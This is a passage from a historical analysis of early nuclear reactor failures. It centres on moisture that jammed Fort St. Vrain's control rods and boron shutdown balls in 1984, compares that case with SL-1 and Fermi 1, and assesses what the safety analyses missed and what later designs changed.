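The clean helium was not always dry, either. In 1985 the staff found that rust had plugged several of the lines that carried it to the drives. Copinger and Moses explain that moisture had corroded the carbon steel pipes and the rust had collected where a three-quarter-inch supply line met an eighth-inch inlet line.

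### Heavy rods with little force behind them

Each of the core's 37 regions had a pair of control rods hung on steel cables from a motor-driven drum. The plant owner's event report, *High Reactor Pressure Scram & Ensuing Control Rod Automatic Insertion Failures* (1984), describes the mechanism. An electric brake held the motor shaft still. In a scram, the current to the brake stopped, springs released the brake, and the weight of the rods unwound the cables. The spinning motor limited the rods' speed to about 1.25 inches a second, so a full drop of 190 inches took two and a half minutes. This was much slower than Alco's four tenths of a second, but the large mass of graphite heated up slowly, and the plant's rules allowed 160 seconds.

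The gearing was the weak point because the motor turned 1,150 times for each turn of the drum, which gave the rods very little leverage over the motor. The two cables together carried about 240 pounds, yet a resistance of only 16 to 20 inch-ounces at the motor shaft could stop the rods from falling, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff's *Preliminary Report Related to the Restart and Continued Operation of Fort St. Vrain* (1984). Sixteen inch-ounces is the twist from a one-pound weight on a one-inch arm. When the company inspected two of the drives that summer, friction in the motors was already 9 to 11 inch-ounces, roughly 45 to 70 per cent of the resistance needed to hold the rods up.

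The rods had failed to drop once before. On 22 February 1982, during a start-up, operators scrammed the reactor by hand while it was still subcritical because the helium was too impure. Two pairs of rods stayed up, and the operators had to drive them in with the motors. The helium was very moist, and the drives had lost their supply of clean helium. The company never identified the cause, and the sticking stopped once the staff had exercised the drives. Moses and Lanning say people thought the rods would not stick again, because the company had just split the buffer helium supply in two and expected fewer leaks.

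In July 1983 the company gave the NRC a stronger assurance in response to questions about high temperatures in the control rod drive mechanisms (CRDMs). Its reply, *Fort St. Vrain CRDM Temperature* (Lee, 1983), said that heat would not keep any pair of rods out of the core. General Atomic, by then called GA Technologies, had calculated how the parts would expand at 138°C and put the chance of the gears jamming at less than one in a million for one drive and less than one in a billion for two.

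The second figure is roughly the result of assuming that drives jam independently. There are 666 ways to choose two drives out of 37, and 666 times a millionth of a millionth is about 0.7 in a billion. But the calculation covered only jamming caused by hot parts no longer fitting together. It left out rust, dirt and moisture, which could affect many drives at once. The omission is understandable because Lee was answering a question about heat, but two rod pairs had stuck in wet helium only seventeen months earlier. He also relied on frequent tests in which the staff let each pair drop about six inches.

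### The night of 22 June 1984

The trouble started with a faulty pressure sensor on a newly installed transformer. It had tripped on 29 May, upsetting the circulators and letting water into the reactor, but the staff had not worked out why. At 2:04 p.m. on 22 June, with the reactor at about 50 per cent power, it tripped again. One of the plant's essential electrical supplies failed briefly, and circulators A and B lost their normal bearing water. Backup water arrived in a surge that upset the buffer helium. Circulator A tripped, the operators struggled to set its shutdown seal, and bearing water climbed the shaft into the reactor. The operators cut reactor power to 30 per cent.

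Within minutes the moisture readings began to rise. The operators tracked the moisture level with an instrument that settled at 40 to 70 parts per million. The real level was probably far higher, since the NRC staff later estimated 1,000 to 1,200 parts per million at the time of the scram. Copinger and Moses mention that water in the sampling lines may have distorted the readings. The plant's rules allowed the operators to keep running while they tried to dry the helium. They had circulator A back in service by about 4:20 p.m. The extra cooling raised the core's reactivity, and the power drifted up to about 40 per cent.

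The operators decided to shut down at about 8 p.m. because of the moisture. By then the purification train was icing up and the only other train was unavailable while the staff regenerated it, so the drives lost their clean helium. At 9:44 p.m., the turbine was off and the reactor was at about 30 per cent power.

The automatic scram came from a circuit meant for a different accident, a burst steam generator tube, which would raise the pressure in the reactor. The circuit scrammed the reactor whenever the pressure was too high for the temperature of the helium. As the reactor cooled that night, the permitted pressure fell, but helium kept entering through the circulator seals and the frozen train stopped it from leaving. The pressure crossed the limit at 12:29 a.m. on 23 June, with the reactor at 23 per cent power.

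Thirty-one pairs of rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. Five pairs did not enter the core, and a sixth fell 5.2 inches and stuck. The operators tried a manual scram, which had no effect. They then pulled the fuses for the six brakes, which should have released the rods even if the scram circuit had failed, but none moved. About 20 minutes after the scram, they put the fuses back, switched on the motors and drove all six pairs into the core.

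The shift supervisor reported the scram to the NRC about half an hour after it happened, but the NRC did not learn about the stuck rods for several more hours. Its inspectors found that the supervisor had exactly followed the plant's procedures for scrams and stuck rods.

### What jammed the rods

Four of the six drives had passed a six-inch drop test the week before. When the staff retested all six after the scram, four passed and two failed, and after further testing all six worked. Because the fault was intermittent, passing a short drop test under normal conditions was poor evidence that the rods would fall after hours in wet helium.

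In July the NRC staff found rust on most parts of the drives the company had opened. They also found marks where water had dripped and a layer of dusty debris that looked like old rust. The corrosion had evidently built up over a long time. The company said it had done no planned preventive maintenance on the drives since installing them in 1974.

Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory reviewed the failures for the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1985). They listed a third set of failures, from January 1985, while the reactor was still shut down.

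| Date | Regions where rods stuck | Drive numbers, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 1982 | 7, 28 | 18, 44 |
| 23 June 1984 | 6, 7, 10, 14, 25, 28 | 29, 18, 14, 25, 7, 44 |
| 14 January 1985 | 28, 31, 32 | 36, 17, 15 |

Both drives that stuck in 1982 stuck again in 1984. If the six failures in 1984 had fallen at random among the 37 drives, the chance of this would have been about one in 44. Exercising the drives in 1982 therefore probably hid the fault without fixing it. Region 28 failed a third time with a different drive, which suggests that the location mattered too. Regions 7 and 28 drew their clean helium from the same branch of the supply, but this is weak evidence, because the other drives that stuck drew on five other branches.

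Nobody established exactly what had jammed the rods. The company's engineers put dirt and moisture into a drive as a test, and it kept working. They blamed debris from wear inside the motor bearings. The Los Alamos engineers agreed that this was likely and thought moisture might have made the dry lubricant, molybdenum disulphide, less slippery, but they rejected the idea that water had washed dirt into the bearings. The evidence that moisture was to blame is therefore circumstantial but strong, because in both 1982 and 1984 the rods stuck when the helium was very wet and the drives had lost their supply of clean helium. Maintaining that supply might not have helped, because the company concluded that moist helium would have reached the motors even at full flow. Moses and Lanning add that the housings were not leaktight.

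The inspections exposed other weaknesses in the drives. Late that summer a control rod cable broke because moisture had leached chlorides out of materials in the reactor, and the chlorides had cracked the cable's stainless steel. The position indicators also became unreliable after the staff depressurised the reactor. In Region 19 both the analogue and the digital readout showed the rods about 40 inches out of the core. The staff did not believe the readouts, so they wound the rods up by hand. It took 330 turns, which proved the rods had been fully in. The readouts agreed because the same shaft drove both sensors. The shaft had probably been damaged when an operator tried to push the rods in too far.

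### The backup system

The reserve shutdown system was meant to work regardless of what happened to the control rods. Each region had a hopper of graphite balls containing boron carbide, held in by a graphite disc. Operators would let high-pressure helium into the hopper to burst the disc and drop the balls down a tube into the core. In a revised event report dated 30 October 1984, the company still described this system as having been "available as designed" during the June scram. Six days later, the staff tested two hoppers at the NRC's request. One emptied completely, but the other, hopper 21, released only about half its balls.

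The balls in the middle of hopper 21 had stuck together and formed a bridge. The company's engineers worked out why in *FSV Reserve Shutdown Absorber Material Evaluation* (1985). The manufacturing specification allowed the balls to contain up to 1 per cent boric oxide. Dry boric oxide hardly evaporates at the temperatures in a hopper, but water turns it into boric acid, which does:

B₂O₃ + H₂O → 2HBO₂

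Boric acid vapour rose from the bottom of the hopper, where the temperature reached about 370°C, and crystallised in the middle, at roughly 150 to 260°C. The crystals cemented the balls together. A full hopper held about 80 pounds of balls, which could contain 0.8 pounds of boric oxide. Ninety grams of water, less than half a cupful, would convert all of it.

The engineers thought the water had come in through a vent line, through the clean helium supply, or both. Whenever operators repressurised the vessel after a shutdown, moist helium flowed up the vent into the hoppers. In very wet conditions, each repressurisation could carry in about 2 grams of water, so 45 of them would supply the 90 grams. Moses and Lanning thought the clean helium line, which had corroded upstream, was the more likely source.

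In 1975, after more than 4,000 gallons of water entered the vessel, the company had found the same crystals in five hoppers, including hopper 21. The balls dropped cleanly when the staff tested them, and in an experiment the slightest movement separated balls that had stuck together. These results were reassuring at the time, and the original balls stayed in service. By 1984 they had spent another nine years in the hoppers, with the reactor running for some of that time.

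Because hopper 21 had this history, its failure is weak evidence of how many of the others would have failed. The company's report, written within three months of the test, records that one of the two hoppers tested failed, although Copinger and Moses write that "several hoppers" did not discharge. The balls from the other hopper looked like new. Even the stuck balls had lost no measurable boron, so any that reached the core would have absorbed neutrons as intended. The design also allowed for two of the 37 hoppers being out of action.

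The rods and the balls were no longer independent shutdown systems. Both sat in the same openings in the top of the vessel and used the same clean helium, so years of moisture could weaken both. The moisture damage was therefore a common-cause failure, even though the two systems worked quite differently. The Oak Ridge investigator who followed the plant for the NRC wrote that it had possibly been running with both systems degraded at the same time.

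### How dangerous it was

In June 1984 the rods that dropped were enough to shut the reactor down. The company calculated that *k* was 0.978 with the other six pairs still out, which is a shutdown margin of 2.25 per cent. The plant's rules required 1 per cent. The company added in a letter to the NRC, *Malfunction of Fort St. Vrain Control Rods To Automatically Insert Following Scram*, that the reactor had met the conditions for cold shutdown before the operators drove in the six pairs. The motors still worked and easily overcame the friction that had stopped the rods from falling.

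A worse accident would have combined more stuck rods with a larger leak, and the water would then have affected the chain reaction. Copinger and Moses give the investigator's account of these effects. Water cools the core, which raises reactivity. Its hydrogen also slows neutrons quickly, so fewer escape from the core or are absorbed while slowing down, which raises reactivity further. But hydrogen also absorbs some of the slow neutrons, which lowers reactivity. With enough water, this absorption outweighs the other effects.

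In August 1984, the investigator concluded that after a partial scram, water might help to keep the core critical but would probably also slow its heating until operators could release the boron balls. This is a reasonable argument that the danger was limited, and the large mass of graphite would have given the operators time, but no one yet knew that some of the balls had stuck together.

The plant's records poorly documented how strongly water affected the core. Moses (2006), in *Lessons Learned from Supporting NRC Licensing and Regulatory Activities*, recalled that after a major leak in 1974 the reactor went critical at a markedly different point from the one expected. The plant then adopted a reference curve for the core's reactivity as an operating limit, but the safety analysis never explained the curve. He also recalled that the original licensing officials were content with lighter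 rules than other power plants faced because they thought of Fort St. Vrain as a research reactor that "could be shutdown immediately if there were any real safety problems". An immediate shutdown depended on the systems that moisture was damaging.

The June scram was serious because the operators could not know beforehand how many rods would drop, and the backup shutdown system was in worse condition than they thought. The event did not come close to releasing radioactive material.

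### Repairs and the 2003 review

The NRC required the company to repair the shutdown systems before restarting the plant. The company agreed to overhaul all 37 drives, replace the cables with ones made of a more resistant alloy, and refill every hopper with balls containing about a tenth as much boric oxide. It also planned to add a two-hour backup supply of clean helium and seals to keep moist helium out of the drives. Under a new procedure, operators would shut the reactor down if the drives lost their clean helium or the moisture level was high.

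The company and the NRC still disagreed about how hot the drives could run. The company proposed a limit of 121°C, relying on calculations that the drives were safe up to 133°C. The NRC set the limit at 102°C because the drives' average temperature in their original tests had not exceeded that.

In 2003, Copinger and Moses reviewed the plant's record for the NRC, using the 96 monthly reports that Oak Ridge had written between 1981 and 1989. They counted 279 events, of which 29 involved moisture or the instruments that measured it. Eighteen of these were releases of moisture into the helium, five were instrument problems, four were leaking tubes and two were blocked lines. Three quarters of them happened between 1982 and 1985.

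Although these made up only a tenth of the events, Copinger and Moses called moisture "arguably the single most important issue". The plant's safety analysis had allowed for a large leak, but people had not clearly understood the long-term effect of small ones, which did more harm.

The rusted rod drives support this conclusion. The evidence from the hoppers fits it less well, because the review started with 1981 and omitted the 4,000 gallons of water that preceded the 1975 crystals. The safety analysis may have covered the immediate effects of a large leak but not the water's effects over the next nine years.

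### Unheeded alarms and closure

In September 1984, while the rod drives were under investigation, the company found water in the space around circulator A, between the two covers that closed its opening in the vessel. The moisture detectors there had sounded repeatedly for several months, but the staff thought they were faulty until they removed them for repair and water ran out.

The NRC's concerns went beyond moisture. GAO, Congress's audit agency, compared Fort St. Vrain with Chernobyl, which also had a graphite core. It reported the NRC's view that Fort St. Vrain's design had a wider margin of safety and that a similar accident was unlikely. But the NRC had also found weaknesses in maintenance, quality assurance and emergency preparedness that reduced safety. After a shutdown to upgrade the electrical system, the NRC refused to let the plant restart until managers had put an improvement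 plan in place.

The plant did run well for a time. Its best month for generating electricity was probably June 1988. Brey (1991), in *Fort St. Vrain operations and future*, gives the date as June 1989 but describes it as the end of a good first half of 1988. The company shut the plant down that July to repair the circulators. Moisture, which Brey thought came mainly from the cooling system in the core support floor, then prolonged the outage considerably. By the end of November the staff had removed 1,000 gallons of water from the reactor.

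On 18 August 1989 the company shut the reactor down again because another pair of control rods had stuck. During the shutdown, staff found many cracks in several of the steam generators' ring headers, large pipes that carried the main steam. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the cracks were unrelated to the stuck rod and would have cost millions of dollars to repair. On 29 August the company's board decided to end nuclear operation permanently.

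The cracks were the immediate reason for closing the plant, but it had never run reliably enough to make an expensive repair attractive. Up to the end of 1983, it had produced less than 21 per cent of the electricity it could have made at full power. Over its ten-year commercial life, it produced only 14.6 per cent.

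## What the safety analyses had missed and what they had right

Before each of these reactors failed, the people running it had seen signs of trouble and found ordinary explanations for them. The table compares the cases. The SL-1 row gives the cause that the AEC's Board of Investigation thought most likely. Fort St. Vrain had no single accident, so its row covers the failure of the shutdown systems.

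| Reactor | Hazard analysed | What happened | First warning | How staff explained it | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Excess reactivity, offset by rods and by boron that would burn up gradually | A man probably pulled the central rod too far by hand, and the power surge killed three | Bowed boron strips, August 1959 | The fuel itself was sound, and sticking rods were an old problem with the seals | Remote site; the building kept in most of the radioactive debris |
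| Fermi 1 | Melted fuel collecting in a critical mass | A loose plate cut off the coolant, and fuel in two subassemblies melted | Hot sodium outlets, June 1966 | Faulty sensors or faulty fuel | Low power; the fuel moved into a less reactive shape; sealed building |
| Fort St. Vrain | A large water leak; corrosion of hot graphite | Six pairs of rods failed to drop, and half the balls in one hopper stuck | Crystals in five hoppers, 1975; two pairs of rods stuck, 1982 | Both systems worked when staff tested them afterwards | Enough rods fell; motors drove in the rest; the graphite heated slowly |

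The designers had considered each of these hazards in general. Argonne knew that SL-1's fuel had far more reactivity than the reactor needed, PRDC knew that fuel might melt, and General Atomic knew that water might get into the helium. But each missed a particular way for trouble to start. These oversights fall into five kinds, though hardly any fit all three reactors well.

### Five kinds of omission

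The maximum credible accident was a sudden event, such as a burst pipe, and engineers who worked from it paid less attention to slow deterioration. SL-1's boron strips and Fort St. Vrain's rod drives both deteriorated slowly. General Atomic's own staff came close to noticing the problem with the drives. In a 1980 paper, Burnette and Baldwin listed three possible effects of moisture at Fort St. Vrain: corroding the graphite, attacking fuel particles whose coatings had failed, and oxidising metal surfaces. They called the oxide film on the metal "undoubtedly beneficial" because it prevents some other kinds of corrosion. That was sensible for a steam generator tube, but in a rod drive, rust could add the few inch-ounces of friction needed to stop it. The first rods stuck fourteen months after the paper appeared.

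Moses and Lanning describe slow damage to the steel wires that held Fort St. Vrain's concrete reactor vessel in compression. The wires were coated in grease, but in March 1984 inspectors found many of them corroded or broken. Bacteria had been producing acetic and formic acid in the wires' enclosures. The vessel did not seem to be in danger.

Fermi 1 fits this pattern only in part. The plates may have worked loose over months, but nobody knows how long it took. Even at SL-1, the lack of a firm limit on lifting a rod dated from the first day.

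The failure at SL-1 is better described as one of maintenance. The crew moved control rods in a fuelled core as a routine job, and the training procedure did not explain its four-inch limit, according to the Board's report in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy print. The Board thought that a working neutron counter, audible in the reactor room, might have warned the crew. This seems optimistic, because the Board estimated that the rod travelled the last six to eight inches past the critical point at about 24 inches a second, which would have given the men a third of a second at most. A counter could have helped more on earlier, slower lifts, when crews could have used it to learn what the rod did.

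Most of Fort St. Vrain's early leaks also happened when circulators were idle or under test. Fermi 1 is the exception, since its fuel melted during an ordinary rise in power.

Fermi 1 is the clearest example of a safety feature causing a fault, because the plates responsible had been installed to make a meltdown less dangerous. Fort St. Vrain had several smaller examples besides the emergency bearing water that leaked into the reactor. Moses and Lanning report that in July 1983 an emergency generator failed to start because its batteries had dried out. The staff had moved the batteries to a neighbouring building, partly to stop them freezing, and the ventilation there had failed. That December, a high wind shook a fire detector loose, which set off the sprinklers over a transformer that supplied essential power.

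A safety measure also caused damage at Dragon, a helium-cooled test reactor in Britain, according to *Advanced Non-Light-Water Reactors Materials and Operational Experience* (Turk, Haas and colleagues, 2019). In 1963 its engineers worked out that water flooding part of the core could cause a power surge, so they decided to dissolve a neutron absorber in the boiler water. The only suitable one, lithium sulphate, corroded the boilers, and the staff had to replace complete boilers thirteen times. SL-1 is a weaker example. Its boron strips held down the core's reactivity and may have jammed the control rods, but by that standard almost any part of a control system could count as a safety feature.

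The rods and boron balls at Fort St. Vrain shared a weakness to moisture, and the plant's emergency power had a similar problem. On 17 May 1983 a storm cut off the plant's outside power. One of the two main standby diesel sets was out of service with corroded valves. The other tripped, and after the staff restarted it, they needed 45 minutes to find and reset the relays that kept it from supplying the essential equipment. The outage did no harm because the reactor had already been shut down for two months. If all cooling had stopped at full power, operators would have had two hours to start lowering the reactor's pressure. In a test in December 1984, both diesel sets failed to take up their loads properly, and the relays again delayed the return of outside power.

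SL-1 may also have had a shared weakness, if the strips that were losing boron were also squeezing the rod channels, but there is little evidence for that. Fermi 1 had no shared weakness that mattered, and its shutdown, dampers and containment building all worked.

Only Fort St. Vrain had alarms that the staff distrusted because they were often false. The Fermi staff doubted their thermocouples, but no history of false readings explains why. At SL-1 the warning was a stuck rod, and nobody doubted that it had stuck, but the men were used to it. More loosely, people at all three reactors gave an abnormal sign the most familiar explanation and did not check it thoroughly. That is common in any workplace, and the familiar explanation is usually correct.

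### What people knew at the time

Hindsight makes the omissions look easier to avoid than they were. In June 1966, an engineer at Fermi 1 had to choose between a blocked inlet, bad fuel and a bad sensor as the explanation, without knowing what would happen in October. Fort St. Vrain would have run even less than it did if its staff had shut it down until they found the root cause of each of the 279 events that Copinger and Moses counted. It is fairer to judge an omission by whether somebody had written the concern down beforehand, or had the facts and a rule that required them to act.

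The managers of SL-1 did badly by that test. When the AEC's hazards staff approved the reactor for 3 megawatts in 1958, they wrote that anyone planning to run it at higher power should first submit a report on the additional hazards and the operating experience at 3 megawatts. The Idaho office let the company raise the power to 4.7 megawatts in November 1960 without asking the hazards staff for another review. People at AEC headquarters also knew about the boron loss, though the reports they received did not class it as serious.

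An even plainer warning came on 23 December 1960, when the crew shut SL-1 down for the last time. Two of the five rods did not fall at all, and a third stuck after half an inch. The operating procedures required each rod to drop within a set time before the reactor could start, but if a rod failed the test, the crew repeated it. Repeating a test is poor protection against an intermittent fault, as the staff at Fort St. Vrain found with their own rods. The company's project manager testified that he had not known of any significant trouble with the rods, or of the log entries.

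The physics of the explosion was also already known. The Board used results from the earlier BORAX experiments to estimate how SL-1's central rod had moved.

Fermi 1 is harder to judge. Its staff had the temperature readings, but inspecting the inlet plenum was slow and awkward, and a sensor fault was a reasonable first guess. That explanation was weaker by August, when the readings had got worse. An engineer in 1959 could have asked, without any new science, how long three small screws would hold a zirconium plate a millimetre thick in a fast stream of sodium, but someone had to think of asking that about a part that was supposed to do nothing unless the core melted.

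Moses and Lanning attribute the chloride damage at Fort St. Vrain to a failure to connect three known facts: some materials in the reactor contained chlorides, water could leach the chlorides out, and chlorides could damage other parts. The Dragon reactor had already had a similar problem in 1974, when it began losing two kilograms of helium a day. Turk and colleagues explain that workers had labelled its stainless steel pipes with PVC tape during commissioning. The tape broke down as the pipes warmed and trapped hydrochloric acid against the steel. Hearing about this might not have helped engineers at Fort St. Vrain, who might well have checked for tape and found none.

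Moses and Lanning concluded that lessons like these "can only be obtained through experience". General Atomic's analysts had thought in 1976 that two engineers working for five years could have avoided nearly all the major circulator problems. Both views seem too strong. Chemists already understood how chlorides crack stainless steel, so in principle analysts could have predicted the cable failure. But a thousand parts make half a million pairs, and an analyst has little to indicate which few dozen interactions are worth studying. Running the plant shows which ones matter, but it is slow and expensive.

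Very little in the three cases was beyond the science of the day. The best candidate is probably the bacteria in the grease.

### What the analyses got right

*Physics testing at Fort St. Vrain* confirmed that the plant's designers had predicted the physics of its core very well. They also controlled the danger they had worried about most, corrosion of the graphite. Burnette and Baldwin found that the plant's limits on moisture had confined most of the graphite's exposure to temperatures at which it hardly reacts. The limits made start-ups slow, but after the equivalent of 174 days at full power, corrosion was minimal. The fuel was releasing very little radioactive gas, and the amount had stayed roughly constant.

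Accident reports rarely include successes of this sort, because investigators write about the hazard that nobody controlled and have no reason to list the ones that engineers foresaw and prevented. Anyone who learns about safety analysis mainly from accidents will therefore think it worse than it is.

The reactor buildings also limited the release of radioactivity. Fermi 1's containment building kept the radioactivity inside the plant. SL-1's building was much weaker, but the explosion did little structural damage, and the building held most of the radioactive particles. Some iodine drifted downwind and settled on the sagebrush, but aerial surveys found no more than twice the normal background on the ground. Radiation inside the SL-1 building reached about 1,000 roentgens an hour, enough to give a fatal dose in well under an hour. The people most exposed afterwards were the rescuers and recovery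 workers, 22 of whom received between 3 and 27 roentgens.

The analyses deserve credit for this, with two reservations. First, none of the outer barriers faced an accident close to the one it was designed for. Fermi 1's building had to hold gas from only two damaged subassemblies, which doesn't show how it would have performed if the whole core had been damaged. Second, the reviewers concentrated on protecting the public, and the analyses did less for a crew standing on the reactor or a power company that needed a working plant. Alco Products stated this priority openly in its report on the APPR-1, which put containment first because Washington was so near.

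### Early units that ran well

Anyone can make first units look dangerous by picking three that failed. Other early reactors did much better.

Yankee Rowe, the water-cooled plant in Massachusetts from the same AEC round as Fermi 1, first went critical in 1960 and produced power until 1991. Its owners closed it permanently the next year rather than pay for the work needed to determine whether decades of neutron exposure had made its steel vessel too brittle. The problem was again slow deterioration, but by then the plant had run for thirty years. It also had an easier start than the others, because its designers could draw on experience with naval reactors and with Shippingport, a Pennsylvania plant of the same general type that had run since 1957.

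EBR-II, the small breeder that the safeguards committee had wanted to see running before Fermi 1, operated until 1994. Turk and colleagues note that it never had a sodium-water reaction. Argonne had given its steam generator double-walled tubes, and other sodium-cooled reactors without such tubes did have these reactions. EBR-II is a good example of the value of safety analysis, since every engineer knew that sodium reacts violently with water and its designers dealt with the danger in advance.

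Peach Bottom 1 started raising its power in January 1967, reached full power in June, and ran until October 1974. Its steam generators never leaked. Philadelphia Electric closed it because it had completed its demonstration and was too small to be economical, as Beck and Pincock explain in *High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactors Lessons Learned* (2011). The coatings on its first load of fuel particles unexpectedly kept failing, and the radioactivity in the reactor rose until the operators changed to a better fuel. Parts of the control rod mechanisms also broke from fatigue. The designers had not allowed for how often the staff would move the mechanisms while testing the plant and training crews, which used up much of the parts' life before start-up.

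The fuel trouble at Peach Bottom helps to explain why Fort St. Vrain's fuel did well. Engineers responded to the trouble first with a double coating and later with an added layer of silicon carbide, and Fort St. Vrain used the improved particles. Its circulators, which had no earlier unit's experience to draw on, did badly. This suggests that earlier operating experience mattered, but the evidence comes from a single plant, and its other new features, such as the concrete vessel, gave less trouble.

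Peach Bottom is also a useful check on the pattern of ignored warnings, because it ran for years with contaminated coolant and only one shutdown resulted. Hydrogen and methane persisted in its helium, which suggested that oil was leaking in. Burnette and Baldwin estimated that one source alone may have supplied 10 to 100 kilograms of oil vapour a year. By the end, carbon coated nearly every metal surface in the circuit, and oil residues had slowed the moisture monitors. If the plant's control rods had stuck, the methane would now be listed as a "first warning" in a table like the one above. Both helium plants ran with a contaminant in the coolant, and the outcome depended on how it happened to affect the machinery.

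A proper answer to the charge of selection would count every first unit and record how each turned out. *Summary of Operational Experience for Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (Brust, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) starts such a count with tables of 14 sodium-cooled fast reactors and seven helium-cooled reactors. Nine of the 14 fast reactors had closed by then, five of them after 20 years or more from first criticality. But these dates are a poor measure of success. Fort St. Vrain lasted 13 years by the same measure and produced very little electricity. The list of fast reactors is also selective in the reactors' favour, because it omits EBR-I and Fermi 1, the two American fast reactors in this history whose fuel melted.

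Turk and colleagues, whose longer study Brust and colleagues summarise, describe faults that surprised the designers at nearly all seven helium reactors. Parts of the core of AVR, a German plant, turned out to be hotter than 1,280°C, about 200°C above the fuel's design limit. At HTTR, in Japan, the plate supporting the core became unexpectedly hot as engineers raised the power. They could not repair it, so they recalculated the margins and decided the plate could withstand the heat. Their list covers problems, so it doesn't show how well the reactors ran the rest of the time. Still, it suggests that new helium reactors normally had some unforeseen fault, though serious ones were much less common.

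### What three cases can support

These three reactors were chosen because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often first units fail. They also provide almost no evidence that the analysts had the danger to the public under control. From first criticality to final shutdown, the reactors lasted about 27 years in all. If each had had a one in ten chance every year of a disaster beyond the site boundary, the chance of getting through those 27 years without one would still have been 0.9²⁷, or about 6 per cent. Supporting the AEC's 1957 guess of one in a million a year with the same confidence would take nearly three million reactor-years without such a disaster.

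One clear exception is enough to refute the claim that a careful written analysis, checked by outside experts, will identify the ways a new design can fail. Fermi 1 is the clearest exception, because its reviewers were unusually thorough and the fault came from a part added for safety. SL-1 is less clear, because so much of what went wrong there was known to people who could have stopped the reactor. All three cases are consistent with the more modest claim that analysis can keep the worst consequences away from the public, but none of them tested it severely.

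The cases also suggest that someone should keep comparing a new reactor's behaviour with its original analysis. Warnings came early enough to be useful, four months before the melt at Fermi 1, sixteen months before the explosion at SL-1 and nine years before the balls stuck at Fort St. Vrain. The AEC's Board thought that regular technical audits by people outside the operating organisation might have led to more caution at SL-1, where nobody had that job after start-up. But Fort St. Vrain is a reason not to expect too much from such monitoring. The NRC had hired Oak Ridge to follow the plant's operating experience from late 1981. The first rods stuck a few months later and everyone concerned knew about it, but six pairs still failed to drop in June 1984.

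## What later reactors took from the three, and what was lost

Later reactors have features that would have prevented or limited each of these failures. A core now has to stay shut down with its strongest control rod out, and control rod drives limit how fast a rod can move. Designers of sodium-cooled reactors shape the fuel inlets so that one object cannot block them, and at least one newer helium reactor has no water in its circulator bearings. The evidence that such changes came from SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain is much better for some than for others, although people often credit them to these three reactors.

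### The strongest rod and the speed limit

The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operation*, part of a 1993 training handbook, defines shutdown margin more strictly than Combustion Engineering did at SL-1. Under its definition, the margin is the amount by which a reactor is below critical with all rods inserted except the strongest, which is assumed to be fully withdrawn. The usual requirement is between 1 and 5 per cent.

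By that measure, SL-1's new core had a margin of about minus 0.8 per cent, because the central rod was worth more than the entire 4.5 per cent margin that the company had calculated. To comply, Argonne would have had to add two to six percentage points, perhaps by fitting some of the four rods it had left out. A man could then have pulled the central rod out completely without starting a chain reaction.

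The rule fits the accident so well that many writers assume the accident led to it. The encyclopedia article *SL 1* states that the accident prompted the rule. Touran (2022), in *The SL-1 disaster*, lists the rule among the lessons but cites no document linking the two. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* makes a more modest claim, also without citing a document, that several other reactor programmes already used the rule and the SL-1 investigation made sure that everyone did.

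The principles behind the AEC's general design criteria for power reactors seem to have developed gradually, though SL-1 may well have sped up the process. When the AEC revised the criteria, it said that the first set, issued for comment in November 1965, contained principles that had "evolved over the years in licensing nuclear power plants".

The rule covers a reactor that is shut down, but one rod can still have a large effect once operators have withdrawn others. According to the NRC, moving a single rod one six-inch notch apparently took some boiling-water reactors in the 1970s from below critical to a power rise with a five-second period, which means power grew tenfold in about eleven and a half seconds. The surge that destroyed SL-1 had a period of about four milliseconds. In every case the boiling-water reactor scrammed long before the power became significant, but the NRC still issued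 a circular and then a bulletin because such quick rises make a reactor hard to control.

The evidence linking limits on withdrawal speed to SL-1 is somewhat stronger. The AEC's Board of Investigation thought that a firm limit on lifting the rod would have prevented the accident. Touran reports that later designers built speed limits into the drives, but again he cites nothing to connect them with the Board's finding. A limit in the drive wouldn't have saved the SL-1 crew. They needed a stop that worked while the drive was disassembled, or a core that met the strongest-rod rule.

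Touran also argues that the SL-1 accident would have been far less destructive without the space above the water in the reactor vessel. The vessel was tightly closed but only partly full, so steam from the core drove a seven-foot column of water upwards at 160 feet a second, and it struck the lid with a pressure of about 10,000 psi. Atomic Insights adds that the vessel was designed for only 400 psi and that the uranium-aluminium fuel vaporised at 2,060°C, whereas the uranium dioxide in modern plants does not melt until 2,800°C. These differences would make the same accident milder today, but they don't show that designers changed fuel or vessels because of SL-1.

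### Inlets that one object cannot block

The change to fuel inlets has the clearest documented link to an accident. *Effect of Partial Blockages in Simulated LMFBR Fuel Assemblies* (Fontana, Kress and colleagues, 1973), written at Oak Ridge for the AEC, states that since the Fermi accident seven years earlier, designers of all liquid-metal fast breeder reactors had arranged the inlets to prevent complete blockage of a subassembly.

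Smaller debris might still get through an inlet, or a fuel pin might swell, and block some of the narrow channels between the pins. The AEC needed to know whether this mattered for the Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), a sodium-cooled test reactor it was building in Washington state. Fontana and colleagues pumped sodium through a bundle of 19 electrically heated rods that imitated the reactor's fuel, and put plates across the bottom to block some of the channels. Even with 24 channels blocked, about half the bundle's flow area, nothing overheated, because the sodium flowed around the plate and spread out again before it reached the heated part.

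A blockage among the heated rods was worse, raising local temperatures by about 55°C at full flow when six channels were closed. The engineers also calculated that if broken fuel, which makes its own heat, filled more than one channel over a long enough stretch, the metal casing of the pins would exceed its temperature limit.

Such faults would be hard to detect from outside. Most of the resistance to flow comes from the long, narrow passages between the pins, so blocking half of a subassembly's area would reduce its flow by only about 5 per cent. By the heat balance used earlier for Fermi 1, the sodium's temperature rise would increase by about the same percentage, around a quarter of the signal that the Fermi staff saw in June 1966 and could not explain. Touran lists early detection of blockages among the lessons of Fermi 1, and on these figures it seems the hardest of them to apply.

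Fontana and colleagues described two ways to deal with this. Engineers could choose the largest believable blockage and show that it did little damage, but they would have to prove that nothing larger could happen. Or they could study blockages of every size and show that instruments would detect each one in time, whatever its cause. The group expected researchers to move towards the second method because it avoids arguments about what is credible. But the FFTF's instruments had already been designed and might not detect a blockage early enough, so for that reactor the group fell back on a "nominally credible" one. The AEC's engineers had learned what to do about a loose plate, but they still relied on judgements about which accidents were credible, the kind of judgement that had led engineers to leave out the loose plate.

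The FFTF ran for nearly ten years with "outstanding performance", according to PNNL, the federal laboratory in Washington state that has worked to preserve the reactor's lessons.

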